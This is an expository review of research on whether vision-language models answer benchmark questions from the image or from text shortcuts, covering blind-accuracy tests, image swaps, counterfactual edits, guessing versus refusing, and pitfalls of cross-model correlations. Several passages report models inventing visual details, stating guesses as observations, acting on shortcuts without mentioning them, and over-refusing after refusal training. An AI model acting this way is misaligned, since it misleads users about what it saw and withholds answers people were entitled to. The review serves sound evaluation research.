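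Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's blind accuracy on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. The model had presumably learned regularities of these datasets, or some of the questions themselves, during training.

#### How much the text can give away

The researchers trained a small text-only model, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, ReXVQA, it beat every leading multimodal model they compared, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The wording must therefore contain enough cues to reach that score. But the result doesn't show that the multimodal models used the same cues when they had the X-rays.

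B-Clean discards every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image, which leaves about a quarter of each benchmark. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% on the full benchmark to 15.4% on the remaining questions, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 68.8% to 23.2%. The discarded questions may also have been the easiest to answer from the image, so these drops may not equal the share of the score that came from shortcuts.

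The MMMU-Pro results are a reason not to treat a correct blind answer as proof that the model uses a shortcut on that question. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered half of the full set correctly blind, yet its score with images was 68.0% before the cleaning and 68.2% after. If it had kept all its correct blind answers when given the images, it could have been right on only 37% of the questions it failed blind. But it scored 68% on the cleaned set, which should have been the harder half of those questions. Some of its correct blind answers were probably lucky guesses that it didn't repeat with the images.

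#### A missing image and a grey one

To test whether a model relies on an image, some researchers remove the image and others replace it with a blank one, and the two methods can lead to opposite conclusions. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026) tested models that choose an action from a picture of the road ahead. When a grey rectangle replaced the picture, a small model called SmolVLM chose the same action as it had with the original in 90.3% of frames. With no image at all, it did so in 9.7%. The first result suggests that the model does not use the image, and the second that it depends on it heavily. SmolVLM's choices depended mostly on whether it received an image, rather than on what the image showed.

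The same study gave models an identical image twice. Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave different answers 2.1% of the time, and Kimi K3 did so 79.2% of the time. A model that often changes its answer when the image stays the same will look sensitive to any change in the image, so tests that count changed answers need this rate as a baseline.

### When the video makes answers worse

In the two-route model, adding an image can never lower accuracy, since $g(1 - s)$ can't be negative. Korkut, Bravo Sarmiento and colleagues (2026), in *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence*, found a benchmark where adding video did lower it. They tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on questions about traffic accidents. They report the visual gain and a "blind gap" (blind accuracy minus the chance rate). The figures are averages over the four models.

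| Benchmark | Blind accuracy (%) | Full accuracy (%) | Blind gap (points) | Visual gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-AU | 53.3 | 48.6 | 33.3 | −4.6 |
| VRU-Accident | 46.9 | 62.6 | 21.9 | 15.7 |
| SUTD-TrafficQA | 30.9 | 42.7 | 5.9 | 11.8 |
| AccidentBench | 30.0 | 33.1 | 4.7 | 3.1 |

Every question in MM-AU asks for the cause of the accident, and one answer sentence is correct 234 times. Models can do well by choosing familiar sentences, and the video apparently led them away from some correct guesses. Giving one of the models more frames, up to 256, made it even less accurate. A negative visual gain means that the shortcut works better than what the model gets from watching the video. If the model ignored the video, the gain would be about zero.

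The blind gap and the visual gain are more informative together than alone. Both are large on VRU-Accident, so its questions contain many text cues, but the video still helps. Both are small on AccidentBench, where these models perform poorly.

Korkut and colleagues also score individual questions. The score rises if text-only models answer correctly and confidently, and falls if the video makes the right answer more probable. A question that models can guess may therefore stay in the test if the video still helps, whereas B-Clean would discard it. Filtering reduced MM-AU from 2,453 questions to 836. For LLaVA-OneVision, a model that played no part in the filtering, the visual gain rose from −0.2 to 7.4 points. But the method favours questions on which today's models use the video well, and it could discard a question that needs the video but is too hard for them.

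Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on traffic data raised its full accuracy on VRU-Accident from 60.9% to 67.2% and its visual gain from 16.5 to 21.9 points. On the filtered MM-AU questions, full accuracy rose from 45.8% to 47.4%, but blind accuracy rose by 4.7 points, so the visual gain fell from 6.5 to 3.4 points. The 1.6-point rise in full accuracy amounts to only about 13 questions. Even so, the same training produced the pattern of ideal evolution on VRU-Accident and something close to opportunistic evolution on MM-AU.

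### Swapping images

One test replaces the image with one from another item, so the input still looks normal. In their medical study, Zafar and colleagues define image sensitivity as the share of answers that change after this swap, and treat a value under 50% as a sign that the answers don't depend on the image's content. That threshold is too strict for some questions, because if "yes" and "no" are equally common answers, a model that reads every image perfectly will change only half its answers when it receives a random other image. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) instead uses "image sensitivity" for the share of answers that stay the same.

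The latter paper also counts separately the items where the real image enables a correct answer and those where the model is wrong with the real image but right with a random one. A visual gain of zero could mean that the image never matters, or that it helps on 20% of items and hurts on another 20%, and only a count by item can distinguish the two. The paper considers errors that disappear with the wrong image unlikely to arise by chance in a model that relies on images. With only a few answer options, though, a lucky guess on the random image can easily produce such a case.

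#### Looking for shortcuts while the image is present

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's use of an image can be detected from its internal activations, without changing the image. They studied two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. They labelled a response as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and as not mirage-like if the model without the image said that it couldn't answer. They then trained simple classifiers to predict the label from the model's activations when the image was present.

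To rule out differences in topic, the researchers compared slightly reworded versions of the same question about the same image. Linear classifiers using the activations that pass from layer to layer were right 57% to 75% of the time on the three benchmarks. Classifiers that compared the two responses in a pair were right 71% to 97% of the time. The internal states seem to differ between the two kinds of response.

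The label is the weak point, and Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that it is a proxy. A model that carefully examines a photograph of a red bus may still be labeled as using a shortcut if it would have guessed "red" without the photograph. The classifiers might therefore be detecting questions that are easy to guess, which would again show that a shortcut is available, not that the model uses it.

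### Hiding all but one image

*ASTERISM* applies the same idea to questions about several images, where a model can rely on visual evidence and still take a shortcut by using only one of the images. The paper collects 32,688 items from 19 benchmarks. Four open models first filtered out some items that could be answered from one image. Two recent models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then audited the rest, and a person settled disagreements. One image was enough for 21.2% of the items, and the question alone was enough for another 3.0%.

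The recovery ratio is the share of the images' total accuracy gain that a single image provides. It is calculated from the model's accuracy with every image greyed out, with one visible, and with all visible.

$$\rho = \frac{A_{\text{one}} - A_{\text{text}}}{A_{\text{all}} - A_{\text{text}}}.$$

If a model scores 40% from the text, 60% with one image and 65% with all of them, one image provides 20 of the 25 points gained from all the images, a ratio of 0.8. Across the 23 models, the median ratio was 0.78 on removed items and 0.18 on kept ones. These medians changed only to 0.65 and 0.14 when images from other items replaced the grey ones, so the result doesn't depend on using grey images. The audit removed items because one image or the question was enough to answer them, so the medians measure how far the items allow shortcuts, and mostly confirm that the audit worked.

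A second experiment comes closer to measuring shortcut use, because the models answered with all the images visible. On the items that need several images, the researchers checked whether a model's wrong answers repeated an answer it had given when shown only one image.

| Model | Wrong answers repeating a one-image answer (%) | Expected by chance (%) | Overall *ASTERISM* score |
|---|---|---|---|
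| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 84.6 | 46.2 | 40.7 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 81.1 | 53.4 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 75.4 | 48.8 | 65.7 |

In a stricter comparison, each of 31 models repeated the answers it gave when shown only one image more often than chance would explain. The models therefore seem to answer from one image even when they are shown all the images and need more than one. Some of this repetition could instead come from consistent errors, since a model that misreads a sign in one photograph will probably misread it again when the other photographs are visible.

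The excess over chance is 28 and 27 points in the two more accurate models, compared with 38 points in the third. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but measuring this excess across many model generations would provide better evidence about the two hypotheses than measuring blind accuracy.

### Weakening the image

Some benchmarks seem resistant to shortcuts when researchers remove the image completely, but less so when they remove most of it. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on POPE's questions about whether an object is present. Accuracy was 94% to 98% with the pictures and 50% to 57% without them, close to the 50% expected by chance. With three-quarters of each picture blacked out, the models still scored 76% to 81%.

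Lan and colleagues conclude that high scores on such benchmarks don't require fine visual detail. That seems right, but the answers may still have been grounded. The visible quarter of a street scene may contain the car in question, in which case the model can answer by ordinary perception. If it contains only a road, the model can still guess that there is a car, which is a shortcut that uses the image, as with the racket and tennis.

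To separate the two, the researchers blacked out only the object. Models still answered that it was present in 67% to 94% of cases on POPE. When a black rectangle covered the object and its immediate surroundings, the range fell to 44% to 84%. Part of that drop is probably because the rectangle also hid the object's outline, which can be fairly good evidence of what the object is, as with a baseball glove.

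A partial effect can also leave accuracy unchanged. If hiding the object lowers a model's probability for "yes" from 95% to 60%, the model still answers "yes". Lan and colleagues therefore measured the decision margin, $\log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no})$, which in this example would fall from 2.94 to 0.41. The margin shrank when they hid the object but stayed well above its level with no image, so the models were using both the object and the rest of the scene.

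Allowing the models to answer "unknown" made little difference in most conditions. Without an image, six of the seven never chose it. Two of those six, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and the largest Qwen3-VL, chose it about 80% of the time when heavy noise covered the picture. Both could therefore detect insufficient evidence in a noisy picture, but apparently not when the picture was missing.

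### Making the shortcut mislead

Lan and colleagues also had Gemini 3 replace the object with an unrelated one, so that the correct answer changed from "yes" to "no". This test measures how often relying on the shortcut leads to a wrong answer. The original and edited pictures form a counterfactual pair, as in concept hacking. Six models still answered "yes" in 27% to 63% of cases, and the oldest, LLaVA-1.5, had the highest rate. Within the Qwen3-VL family, the rate was 27% at 4 billion parameters, 34% at 8 billion and 35% at 32 billion. The two larger versions had also said "yes" somewhat more often on the original pictures, so the increase may partly reflect a general tendency to say "yes".

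Counterfactual tests are the best way to detect a shortcut overriding the image, provided that the model can detect what was changed. They are less informative about ordinary items, where the shortcut and the image agree. A model might follow the shortcut by default and process the image in detail only when it detects something unusual. It would then do well on altered items while using the shortcut on most ordinary ones.

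Shortcuts can also mislead recent agents. In *Beyond the Task* (2026), multimodal agents searched a set of rooms for requested items and could use a regularity to choose where to look first. When the regularity held, GPT-6.1 Sol went straight to the right room 23 percentage points more often than without it. When the regularity pointed to the wrong room, the agent went there 59% of the time, compared with 34% by chance.

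### Checking the steps

Another approach is to test whether a model also has the perception and knowledge that a proper solution requires. *MMEvalPro* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adds two easier questions to each of 2,138 existing ones. The first asks what is in the image, and the second tests the knowledge needed for the answer. If the original question asks for the size of an angle, the first might ask which angle in the figure has a certain name. A model gets credit for "genuine accuracy" only if it answers all three correctly.

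Without images, GPT-4o scored 67.6% on the original questions from ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, but its genuine accuracy was 10.3%. On MMMU questions, adding images raised its ordinary accuracy from 46.1% to 54.9% and its genuine accuracy from 8.7% to 25.1%. Genuine accuracy, the stricter measure, separates a model with images from one without them much more clearly.

However, much of the fall in scores comes from requiring three correct answers instead of one. Someone picking at random among four options would get one question right 25% of the time, but all three right only 1.6% of the time. A model that fails the perception question may also have misunderstood that easier question, or solved the original in a different way. Passing all three shows that the model could have solved the problem properly, but it may still have used a shortcut.

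Grading a model's written reasoning should show more about how it reached its answer than grading the answer alone. *Beyond Final Answers* (Barrios and Jin, 2026) describes a model that was asked which of three game consoles was the smallest. The model stated that the middle console was larger than the others, then chose it as the smallest, which was correct. An ordinary benchmark gives this response full credit because the final answer is right.

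The CRYSTAL benchmark has 6,372 questions with an average of 11.6 reference steps each. Four models, given the correct answers, wrote the steps, and then a fifth model and a person checked them. A program compares the tested model's steps with the reference steps by similarity of meaning. Precision is the share of the model's steps that match a reference step, and recall is the share of reference steps that the model covered.

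For 19 of 20 models, precision was higher than recall. GPT-5 had the highest accuracy (58.0%), with a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.48. GPT-5-mini was slightly less accurate (55.6%) but covered more of the reference steps, with a recall of 0.67. Size had no consistent effect. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL matched the reference steps better than the 8-billion-parameter version but was 8 points less accurate.

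Barrios and Jin call the pattern of high precision and low recall cherry-picking. A less troubling explanation may be that models, like people, write short explanations and leave out obvious steps. The matching is also lenient. In a check of 100 pairs of steps, many of them deliberately borderline, a person rejected 16 of the 53 matches the program had accepted.

A model's intermediate steps may still respond to the image when its final answer doesn't. *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (2026) scored how well individual steps matched the visual evidence. In all eight models tested, including GPT-4o and older systems, disturbing that evidence changed the step scores more than it changed the accuracy of the final answers.

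But convincing steps do not prove that an answer is grounded. The text-only model trained on X-ray questions in *MIRAGE* never received an X-ray, yet its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones. Models can also use a shortcut without mentioning it. In *Beyond the Task*, GPT-6.1 Sol clearly acted on the regularity but mentioned it in only 7% of episodes.

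## When a guess is a skill and when it is a fault

If a photograph shows a London double-decker bus at dusk, too dark for anyone to be sure of its colour, "probably red" is a good answer. It is a guess, but a model that makes such guesses more often than its predecessor isn't necessarily worse. The dispute about shortcuts is partly about how to count them. One side considers inference from limited evidence part of understanding a scene. The other side replies that such inference shouldn't earn credit on a vision test, and that someone who reads "red" may believe the model saw the colour.

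### The argument from competence

People constantly combine what they perceive with what they expect or have heard. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, review evidence that they do so according to reliability. When people both see and touch an object and the experimenter adds noise to the view, for example, they rely more on touch. For two independent cues with normally distributed errors, the best weight to put on the image is

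$$w = \frac{1/\sigma_v^2}{1/\sigma_v^2 + 1/\sigma_t^2},$$

where $\sigma_v$ and $\sigma_t$ are the typical errors of an estimate from the image and from the text. If the image is twice as precise as the text, $w$ is 0.8, and if it is half as precise, $w$ is 0.2. An observer who follows this rule relies more on text as the image gets worse, and is more accurate as a result. Anyone who counted all use of text as a shortcut would be penalising the best available strategy.

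Xie and Alanwar tested whether six open models follow the rule. Each model estimated the position of a marker on a ruled line from two sources that disagreed slightly, a blurred image and a sentence giving a range. All six gave the image more weight when it was relatively more reliable, but their weights changed only 11% to 82% as much as they should have. The models copied the midpoint of the sentence's range in 39% to 78% of their answers. A model that copies the text on most trials and reads the image on the others can have a sensible average weight without combining the two.

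They also recoloured objects in photographs, such as a banana made purple, and asked for the colour of either "the banana" or "the object". Naming the object made the models 4 to 9 percentage points less likely to report the colour in the image. In five of the six models, this effect became relatively larger as the researchers reduced the colour in the photograph. That is the right direction, since a prior should matter more when the evidence is weaker. Whether the models relied on the prior by the right amount is unknown, because the researchers' prediction of ideal behaviour failed a calibration check.

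Even a model that guesses perfectly may be of little use to someone who needs to know whether it can interpret images. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) reports that text-only models were about as accurate as multimodal ones, although only models that used the image reached the level of radiologists. A model that guesses from how common a finding is will be right about most patients and wrong about the unusual ones, who most need someone to read the scan. If the model doesn't mark its guesses, a doctor can't tell which answers to check.

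### Four kinds of guess

The argument is easier to settle for particular cases than for guessing in general. These four examples come from tests of recent models:

- An inference from partial evidence, stated as an inference. A clip shows only the neck of a stringed instrument, and a model answers, "It looks like a guitar."
- An inference stated as fact. A worker scrapes a patch of floor next to finished flooring. Asked what work comes next, Qwen3-VL-8B gives an answer without any qualification.
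- An answer drawn from a flaw in the test. Gemini 2.5 Pro received four answer options (car engine, refrigerator, frying pan and glass bottle) without the question. It correctly chose the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen.
- An invented description. A clip begins with a man already at his desk, and Qwen3-VL-32B describes what he did before that.

The engine example comes from *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025), and the other three come from *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues*. The missing question asked what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer but belongs in a kitchen, the model chose the glass bottle.

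The guitar and floor examples involve the same skill and differ only in what the user learns about the evidence. Ordinary accuracy scores don't measure this difference and may even be higher when a model invents evidence. GPT-5.1 scored lower in *MIRAGE* when asked to guess, so a developer who cared only about the score would have a reason to let it invent the missing image.

### Do video models guess when they should?

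*Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues*, published in November 2026, tested ten models on 1,721 questions about 598 silent clips of everyday activities. Annotators divided the questions into three levels:

- 661 were answerable, because the clip shows the answer.
- 429 were guessable, because something visible narrows the answer to a few candidates.
- 631 were unanswerable, because nothing visible favours one answer over another.

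The right responses are a definite answer, a guess that expresses uncertainty, and a refusal. Each model received every question with a plain prompt that asked for a brief answer and with a three-way prompt that explicitly allowed all three responses.

With the plain prompt, the models inferred an answer that fitted the clue for an average of 76.8% of the guessable questions, but they expressed it as a guess only 1.1% of the time. When they didn't receive the video, the average fell to 47.6%, so they were clearly using the clips.

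The three-way prompt mostly produced refusals instead of guesses. VideoLLaMA3-7B refused 59.7% of the guessable questions and guessed appropriately on only 1.9%, while GPT-6.1 Terra guessed appropriately on 49.8%.

#### A score for matching the response to the evidence

The researchers also measured how much the type of response reveals about the level of the question. If $L$ is the level and $R$ the type of response, the score is

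$$100 \cdot \frac{I(L;R)}{H(L)}.$$

Here $H(L)$ is the uncertainty about the level before seeing the response, and $I(L;R)$ is how much of that uncertainty the response removes. The score is 0 if a model responds in the same way at every level, and 100 if the type of response always identifies the level.

A model that never guesses can score at most 61.6, by answering every answerable question and refusing all the others, which removes 0.961 of the 1.561 bits of uncertainty. With the three-way prompt, GPT-6.1 Terra had the highest score of the ten models, 44.9. It would have scored higher by never guessing, if it had separated answerable questions perfectly from the rest. With the plain prompt it scored 18.2.

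The score measures only whether a model's responses differ between levels, not whether they are appropriate. A model that refused every answerable question, answered every unanswerable one and guessed on the rest would score 100, so the score should be read alongside the rates of appropriate responses.

#### Questions that begin with "why"

Whether models guessed depended much less on the evidence when the question asked for a cause. The table shows how often several models guessed, correctly or not, with the three-way prompt. The figures are percentages and cover only the first-person clips, which supplied all the guessable and unanswerable "why" questions.

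| Model | "Why" questions, clue | "Why" questions, no clue | Other questions, clue | Other questions, no clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 68.4 | 33.3 | 54.8 | 12.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 35.4 | 9.6 | 24.8 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 23.9 | 30.7 | 27.6 | 6.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 56.4 | 54.1 | 28.9 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 48.3 | 52.0 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 60.7 | 65.3 | 11.6 | 3.7 |

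GPT-6.1 Terra guessed about twice as often on "why" questions when there was a clue. Its guessing depended more on clues across the whole benchmark, where it guessed on 56.6% of questions with a clue and 15.7% of those without one. Six of the eight open models guessed on "why" questions at least as often without a clue as with one. Only 75 "why" questions had no clue, so the slightly higher rates without a clue may be due to chance, but there is no sign that a clue makes these models more likely to speculate about a cause. In one silent clip, a woman turned her head for a reason outside the frame, and both responses printed in the paper attributed this to a sound.

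#### Training models to guess

The researchers then trained two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B on 546 new questions. The versions differed only in the target responses for the 147 guessable questions. One version learned to refuse them, while the other learned to answer in the form "Probably X, because C", where C is the visible clue.

Training on refusals made the model refuse 91.6% of the guessable questions in the benchmark, and its refusals of answerable questions rose from 2.7% to 15.7%. Training on guesses raised appropriate guessing from 1.6% to 40.4% with no increase in refusals of answerable questions. Training on guesses worked equally well on first-person clips, although all the training clips were third-person. The researchers didn't train the vision encoder, so the model could presumably already detect many of the clues and needed to learn how to use them.

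However, training on guesses also led the model to answer more "why" questions that it should have refused. Its refusal rate on unanswerable "why" questions fell from 70.7% to 41.3%, while its rate on other unanswerable questions from the same clips rose from 89.0% to 93.9%. The model had apparently learned, in part, to guess when asked about causes, whether or not the clip contains a clue.

### When the answer options are enough

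Two studies of text-only questions suggest that a model can answer from the options alone without doing anything superficial. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger gave 12 language models the options without the questions. GPT-5 answered 55.7% correctly on ARC, a set of school science questions. The researchers then classified the strategies that three models used in 180 samples of written reasoning.

Some strategies were shallow, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. But the models more often recalled relevant facts, ruled out false statements or tried to work out what the question was. When they guessed the question, their guess matched the real question 83% of the time if the final answer was correct and 9% of the time if it was wrong. Shallow strategies were more common in failures than in successes.

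*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to audit 12 benchmarks. One question has four options: styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and soda can. Given only these options, a model might choose the can because it is the only drink, or because it infers that the question is probably about recycling. The audit counts an item as having a shortcut only if models choose the right option and also fail to infer the question. Adding this second condition reduced the share of suspect items on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 83% to 6%.

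That reduction may be too large. The same audit found 47% of TruthfulQA's questions online, so a model that appears to infer a question might have memorized it during training. Written reasoning is also imperfect evidence of how a model chose its answer, although the reasoning in the earlier study passed several standard checks.

The distinction is also less useful for multimodal tests. Someone who works out a missing science question and answers it has shown knowledge of science, which the test's designers wanted to measure. If a model works out that a missing question is about London buses and answers "red", it has shown knowledge of London. Its reasoning may be impressive, but the answer should not earn credit on a test of vision.

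### Where language priors help and where they interfere

Language priors can help with one part of a visual task and interfere with another. *Learning to See Before Seeing* found that visual reasoning depends mainly on what the language model learned from text, whereas perception depends more on later training with images. Reducing the training data aimed at perception hurt performance most on general visual questions and on reading text and charts.

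Interference is easiest to measure with images that contradict expectations. In *Seeing is Believing*, Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 4,500 images of rare but possible scenes. In one, a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum that equals 114. When asked what the boy wrote, most of the models they tested answered 114.

The researchers first recorded each model's answers without the images. They excluded the few questions it got right, then measured how often it repeated its wrong answers when given the images. They call this the prior adherence rate.

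| Model | Correct without the image (of 4,500) | Prior adherence with the image (%) | Accuracy with the image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 236 | 63.2 | 28.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 198 | 55.4 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 160 | 42.8 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 119 | 37.0 | 54.9 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 182 | 51.5 | 42.9 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 102 | 30.0 | 63.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 39 | 26.0 | 69.9 |

Ma and colleagues' results mostly contradict their claim that prior adherence doesn't improve with scale. Prior adherence fell at every step up in size in Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5, and in InternVL3 it stopped falling only between the two largest versions. The exceptions they mention concern particular categories of question.

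The right answers here are the unexpected ones, so a model with strong, conventional priors should almost never give them without the image. Larger models gave fewer of them in that condition (first column), which suggests that their priors were stronger or closer to common sense. Yet they followed those priors less when they had the image. This is good evidence for ideal evolution on questions where the prior is wrong.

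Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but most of their remaining mistakes still repeated their blind answers, the ones they gave without the visual input. Dividing prior adherence by the overall error rate shows that this was true of 81% to 90% of the mistakes made by each model in the table.

Weakening all of a model's priors is a poor remedy. One method penalises the answers that a model would give with an empty image. In Qwen3-VL-8B, it cut prior adherence from 42.7% to 32.1%, but it also reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell from 55.9% to 41.9% on MMMU-Pro and from 71.5% to 53.1% on RealWorldQA, which uses ordinary photographs. Some of the drop on MMMU-Pro may come from losing shortcuts, since models can answer many of its questions without the image, but most of it more likely comes from losing useful knowledge.

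Ma and colleagues did better by training the model on sentences about rare scenes that contradict its strongest priors. Prior adherence fell to 35.1%, and accuracy on both benchmarks stayed about the same. By contrast, asking the model to reason step by step raised prior adherence to 47.7%.

### A criterion for judging guesses

A guess is a skill if it follows the evidence and the response makes clear that it is a guess. Researchers can check the first condition by removing the evidence and seeing whether the guess changes or disappears. They can check the second by seeing whether a reader could tell from the response alone that the model was guessing.

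The guitar answer meets both conditions. The answer about the floor meets the first if it would change with the neighbouring flooring, but it fails the second because a user would take it for an observation. The story about the man at his desk meets neither. Choosing the engine because it doesn't belong in a kitchen fails the first condition, since the choice depended on how the options were written.

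Disclosing a guess is not enough, because a model could add "probably" to every answer. LLaVA-Video-7B guessed on about two-thirds of the "why" questions when the clip contained no clue, so its expressions of uncertainty are weak evidence of how much it saw.

By this criterion, a model can improve even as its blind accuracy rises. The 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL answered 29.2% of the answerable video questions correctly without the video and 83.4% with it. The 32-billion-parameter version answered 42.2% correctly without the video and 94.4% with it. The larger version was also better at recognising when it lacked evidence. With the plain prompt, it refused 23.4% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 6.1% for the smaller version, though it still gave a definite answer to 73.4% of them.

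## What a correlation between accuracy and shortcut use can show

Accuracy rose both with and without the video from the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL to the 32-billion-parameter one. A chart of a few dozen models would probably slope upwards too. A correlation coefficient summarises such a chart in one number, which is +1 if the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and about 0 if there is no linear trend. A positive correlation across models is only weak evidence for opportunistic evolution on its own, because several ordinary causes can produce one even if no model relies on shortcuts more than its predecessor did. A negative correlation is weak evidence for the same reason.

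### Accuracy includes the answers that shortcuts win

A benchmark score counts every correct answer, including those that a model reached by a shortcut. Let $G$ be the share of items a model gets right from the image and $S$ the share it gets right only by a shortcut, so that its accuracy is $A = G + S$. Suppose that $G$ and $S$ are unrelated across models. Accuracy still correlates with shortcut use, because $S$ is part of $A$:

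$$\text{corr}(A, S) = \frac{\sigma_S}{\sqrt{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_S^2}},$$

where $\sigma_G$ and $\sigma_S$ are the standard deviations of the two parts across models. If the two parts vary equally, the correlation is 0.71. If $G$ varies twice as much as $S$, it is 0.45.

Solving more items from the image also leaves fewer that a shortcut can add to the score. In the two-route model, shortcut use is $S = (1-g)s$, where $g$ is the share of items the model solves from the image and $s$ is how often its shortcut works on the rest. The correlation between accuracy and shortcut use is exactly +1 if models differ only in $s$, and exactly −1 if they differ only in $g$. Its sign therefore depends on which ability varies more among the models tested.

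Other measures are biased towards showing ideal evolution because they are calculated from full accuracy. As full accuracy rises, the visual gain tends to rise and the retention ratio tends to fall. If both models had a blind accuracy of 55%, the least accurate model in *HumanVQA* (57% with the images) would have a retention ratio of 0.96, and the most accurate (94%) would have a ratio of 0.59.

Accuracy and shortcut use are also correlated across individual questions, but the sign of the correlation can depend on how a shortcut is defined. In their audit of multiple-choice benchmarks, Balepur and colleagues found that models were much more accurate on questions they could also answer from the options alone. Under a stricter definition, which excludes cases where models had inferred the question from the options, accuracy was slightly lower on shortcut questions than on the rest.

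### Capability raises both scores

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) found that three underlying components explained about 97% of the variation in language models' scores on standard benchmarks. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that model rankings on reasoning tests often agreed with rankings on knowledge tests as closely as they agreed with rankings on other reasoning tests.

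Full and blind accuracy should therefore correlate whether or not shortcuts explain high scores. If general capability correlates at 0.8 with each of them, and nothing else connects them, they will correlate with each other at 0.64. They are also measured on the same questions, in the same answer format. Desai and colleagues found that a shared format was about twice as strong a predictor of how much two benchmarks correlate as a shared subject.

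One remedy is to measure capability separately. *Safetywashing* (2024) does this for safety benchmarks by computing a general capability score for each model and checking how closely the safety score correlates with it. Researchers could do the same with a measure of shortcut use. They could also subtract the effect of capability from both the accuracy and shortcut scores and check how much the two still correlate, as Desai and colleagues suggest for future work on benchmarks in general.

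But subtracting capability may remove what is in dispute, since both hypotheses are about what happens as capability rises. It is also hard to know what is being subtracted. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor in a large collection of benchmark results appeared to be a stand-in for model size. It matters more whether the shortcut measure captures a shortcut's availability or its use, since availability can rise with capability even if every model always checks the photograph.

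### Opposite trends within and between families

A correlation across models can also have the opposite sign from the trend within every model family. Here are two invented families with three versions each. The shortcut rate is the percentage of answers that rely on a shortcut.

| Version | Family X: accuracy | Family X: shortcut rate | Family Y: accuracy | Family Y: shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
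| First | 50 | 30 | 70 | 45 |
| Second | 55 | 27 | 75 | 42 |
| Third | 60 | 24 | 80 | 39 |

In both families, each new version is 5 points more accurate than the last and its shortcut use is 3 points lower, so the correlation within each family is −1. Across all six models, the correlation is about +0.76. Family Y is more accurate than the other family and uses more shortcuts, perhaps because its developer trained it on different data, and this gap outweighs the trend within the families. Someone who saw only the pooled figure would wrongly conclude that models use more shortcuts as they improve.

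This can happen in real data. In the text-only scores from *Modality Fault Lines*, the trend among the Gemini models ran opposite to the trend between proprietary and open models.

Teney, Lin and colleagues report a clearer case from image classifiers in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2023). They compared accuracy on familiar data, which resembles the training data, with accuracy on unfamiliar data, which comes from a different source. Relying on a cue that works only in familiar data should raise accuracy there and lower it on unfamiliar data. They took ten networks that differed only in the random seed of their initial training, and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, the versions that were more accurate on familiar data were less accurate on unfamiliar data. This trade-off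 disappeared when the researchers pooled the ten networks and plotted only the versions with ten passes, as a typical comparison of finished models would. They found similar trade-offs in four of five further datasets.

Pooling items can also hide a reversal. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for groups of items on which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. Some of these groups made up more than half of the test set, even though the overall correlation was positive. Searching enough items will turn up some such group by chance, so it matters that the items in each group were also related in content. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes a medical example in which some of the best models for reading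 chest X-rays at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another.

### Too few models, and too closely related

The correlation of 0.76 in the invented example comes from six models. Even if these were unrelated, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from −0.13 to 0.97. With 20 unrelated models, it would run from 0.48 to 0.90. Models from one family share data, design and often weights, so six versions from two families provide less information than six unrelated models. Desai and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole families instead of single models when they estimate a correlation's uncertainty. Their 53 models come from 31 families, far more than in most comparisons of shortcut use.

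The correlation is also less certain when most models score near the maximum. If most score between 94% and 97%, a few ambiguous questions can decide their order, and the correlation may depend on one weak model. Desai and colleagues excluded four benchmarks because the best model scored barely higher than the median one. Blind accuracy can have the same problem when models score near chance.

### How a negative correlation can mislead

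If more accurate models have lower blind accuracy (accuracy without the images), this may be because they decline to answer more often rather than because they rely less on shortcuts. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, GPT-5.5 returned an empty response to 78.9% of questions when the images were removed and 38.4% when they were included. Marking the empty responses as wrong would give GPT-5.5 a low blind accuracy that had nothing to do with how it uses images.

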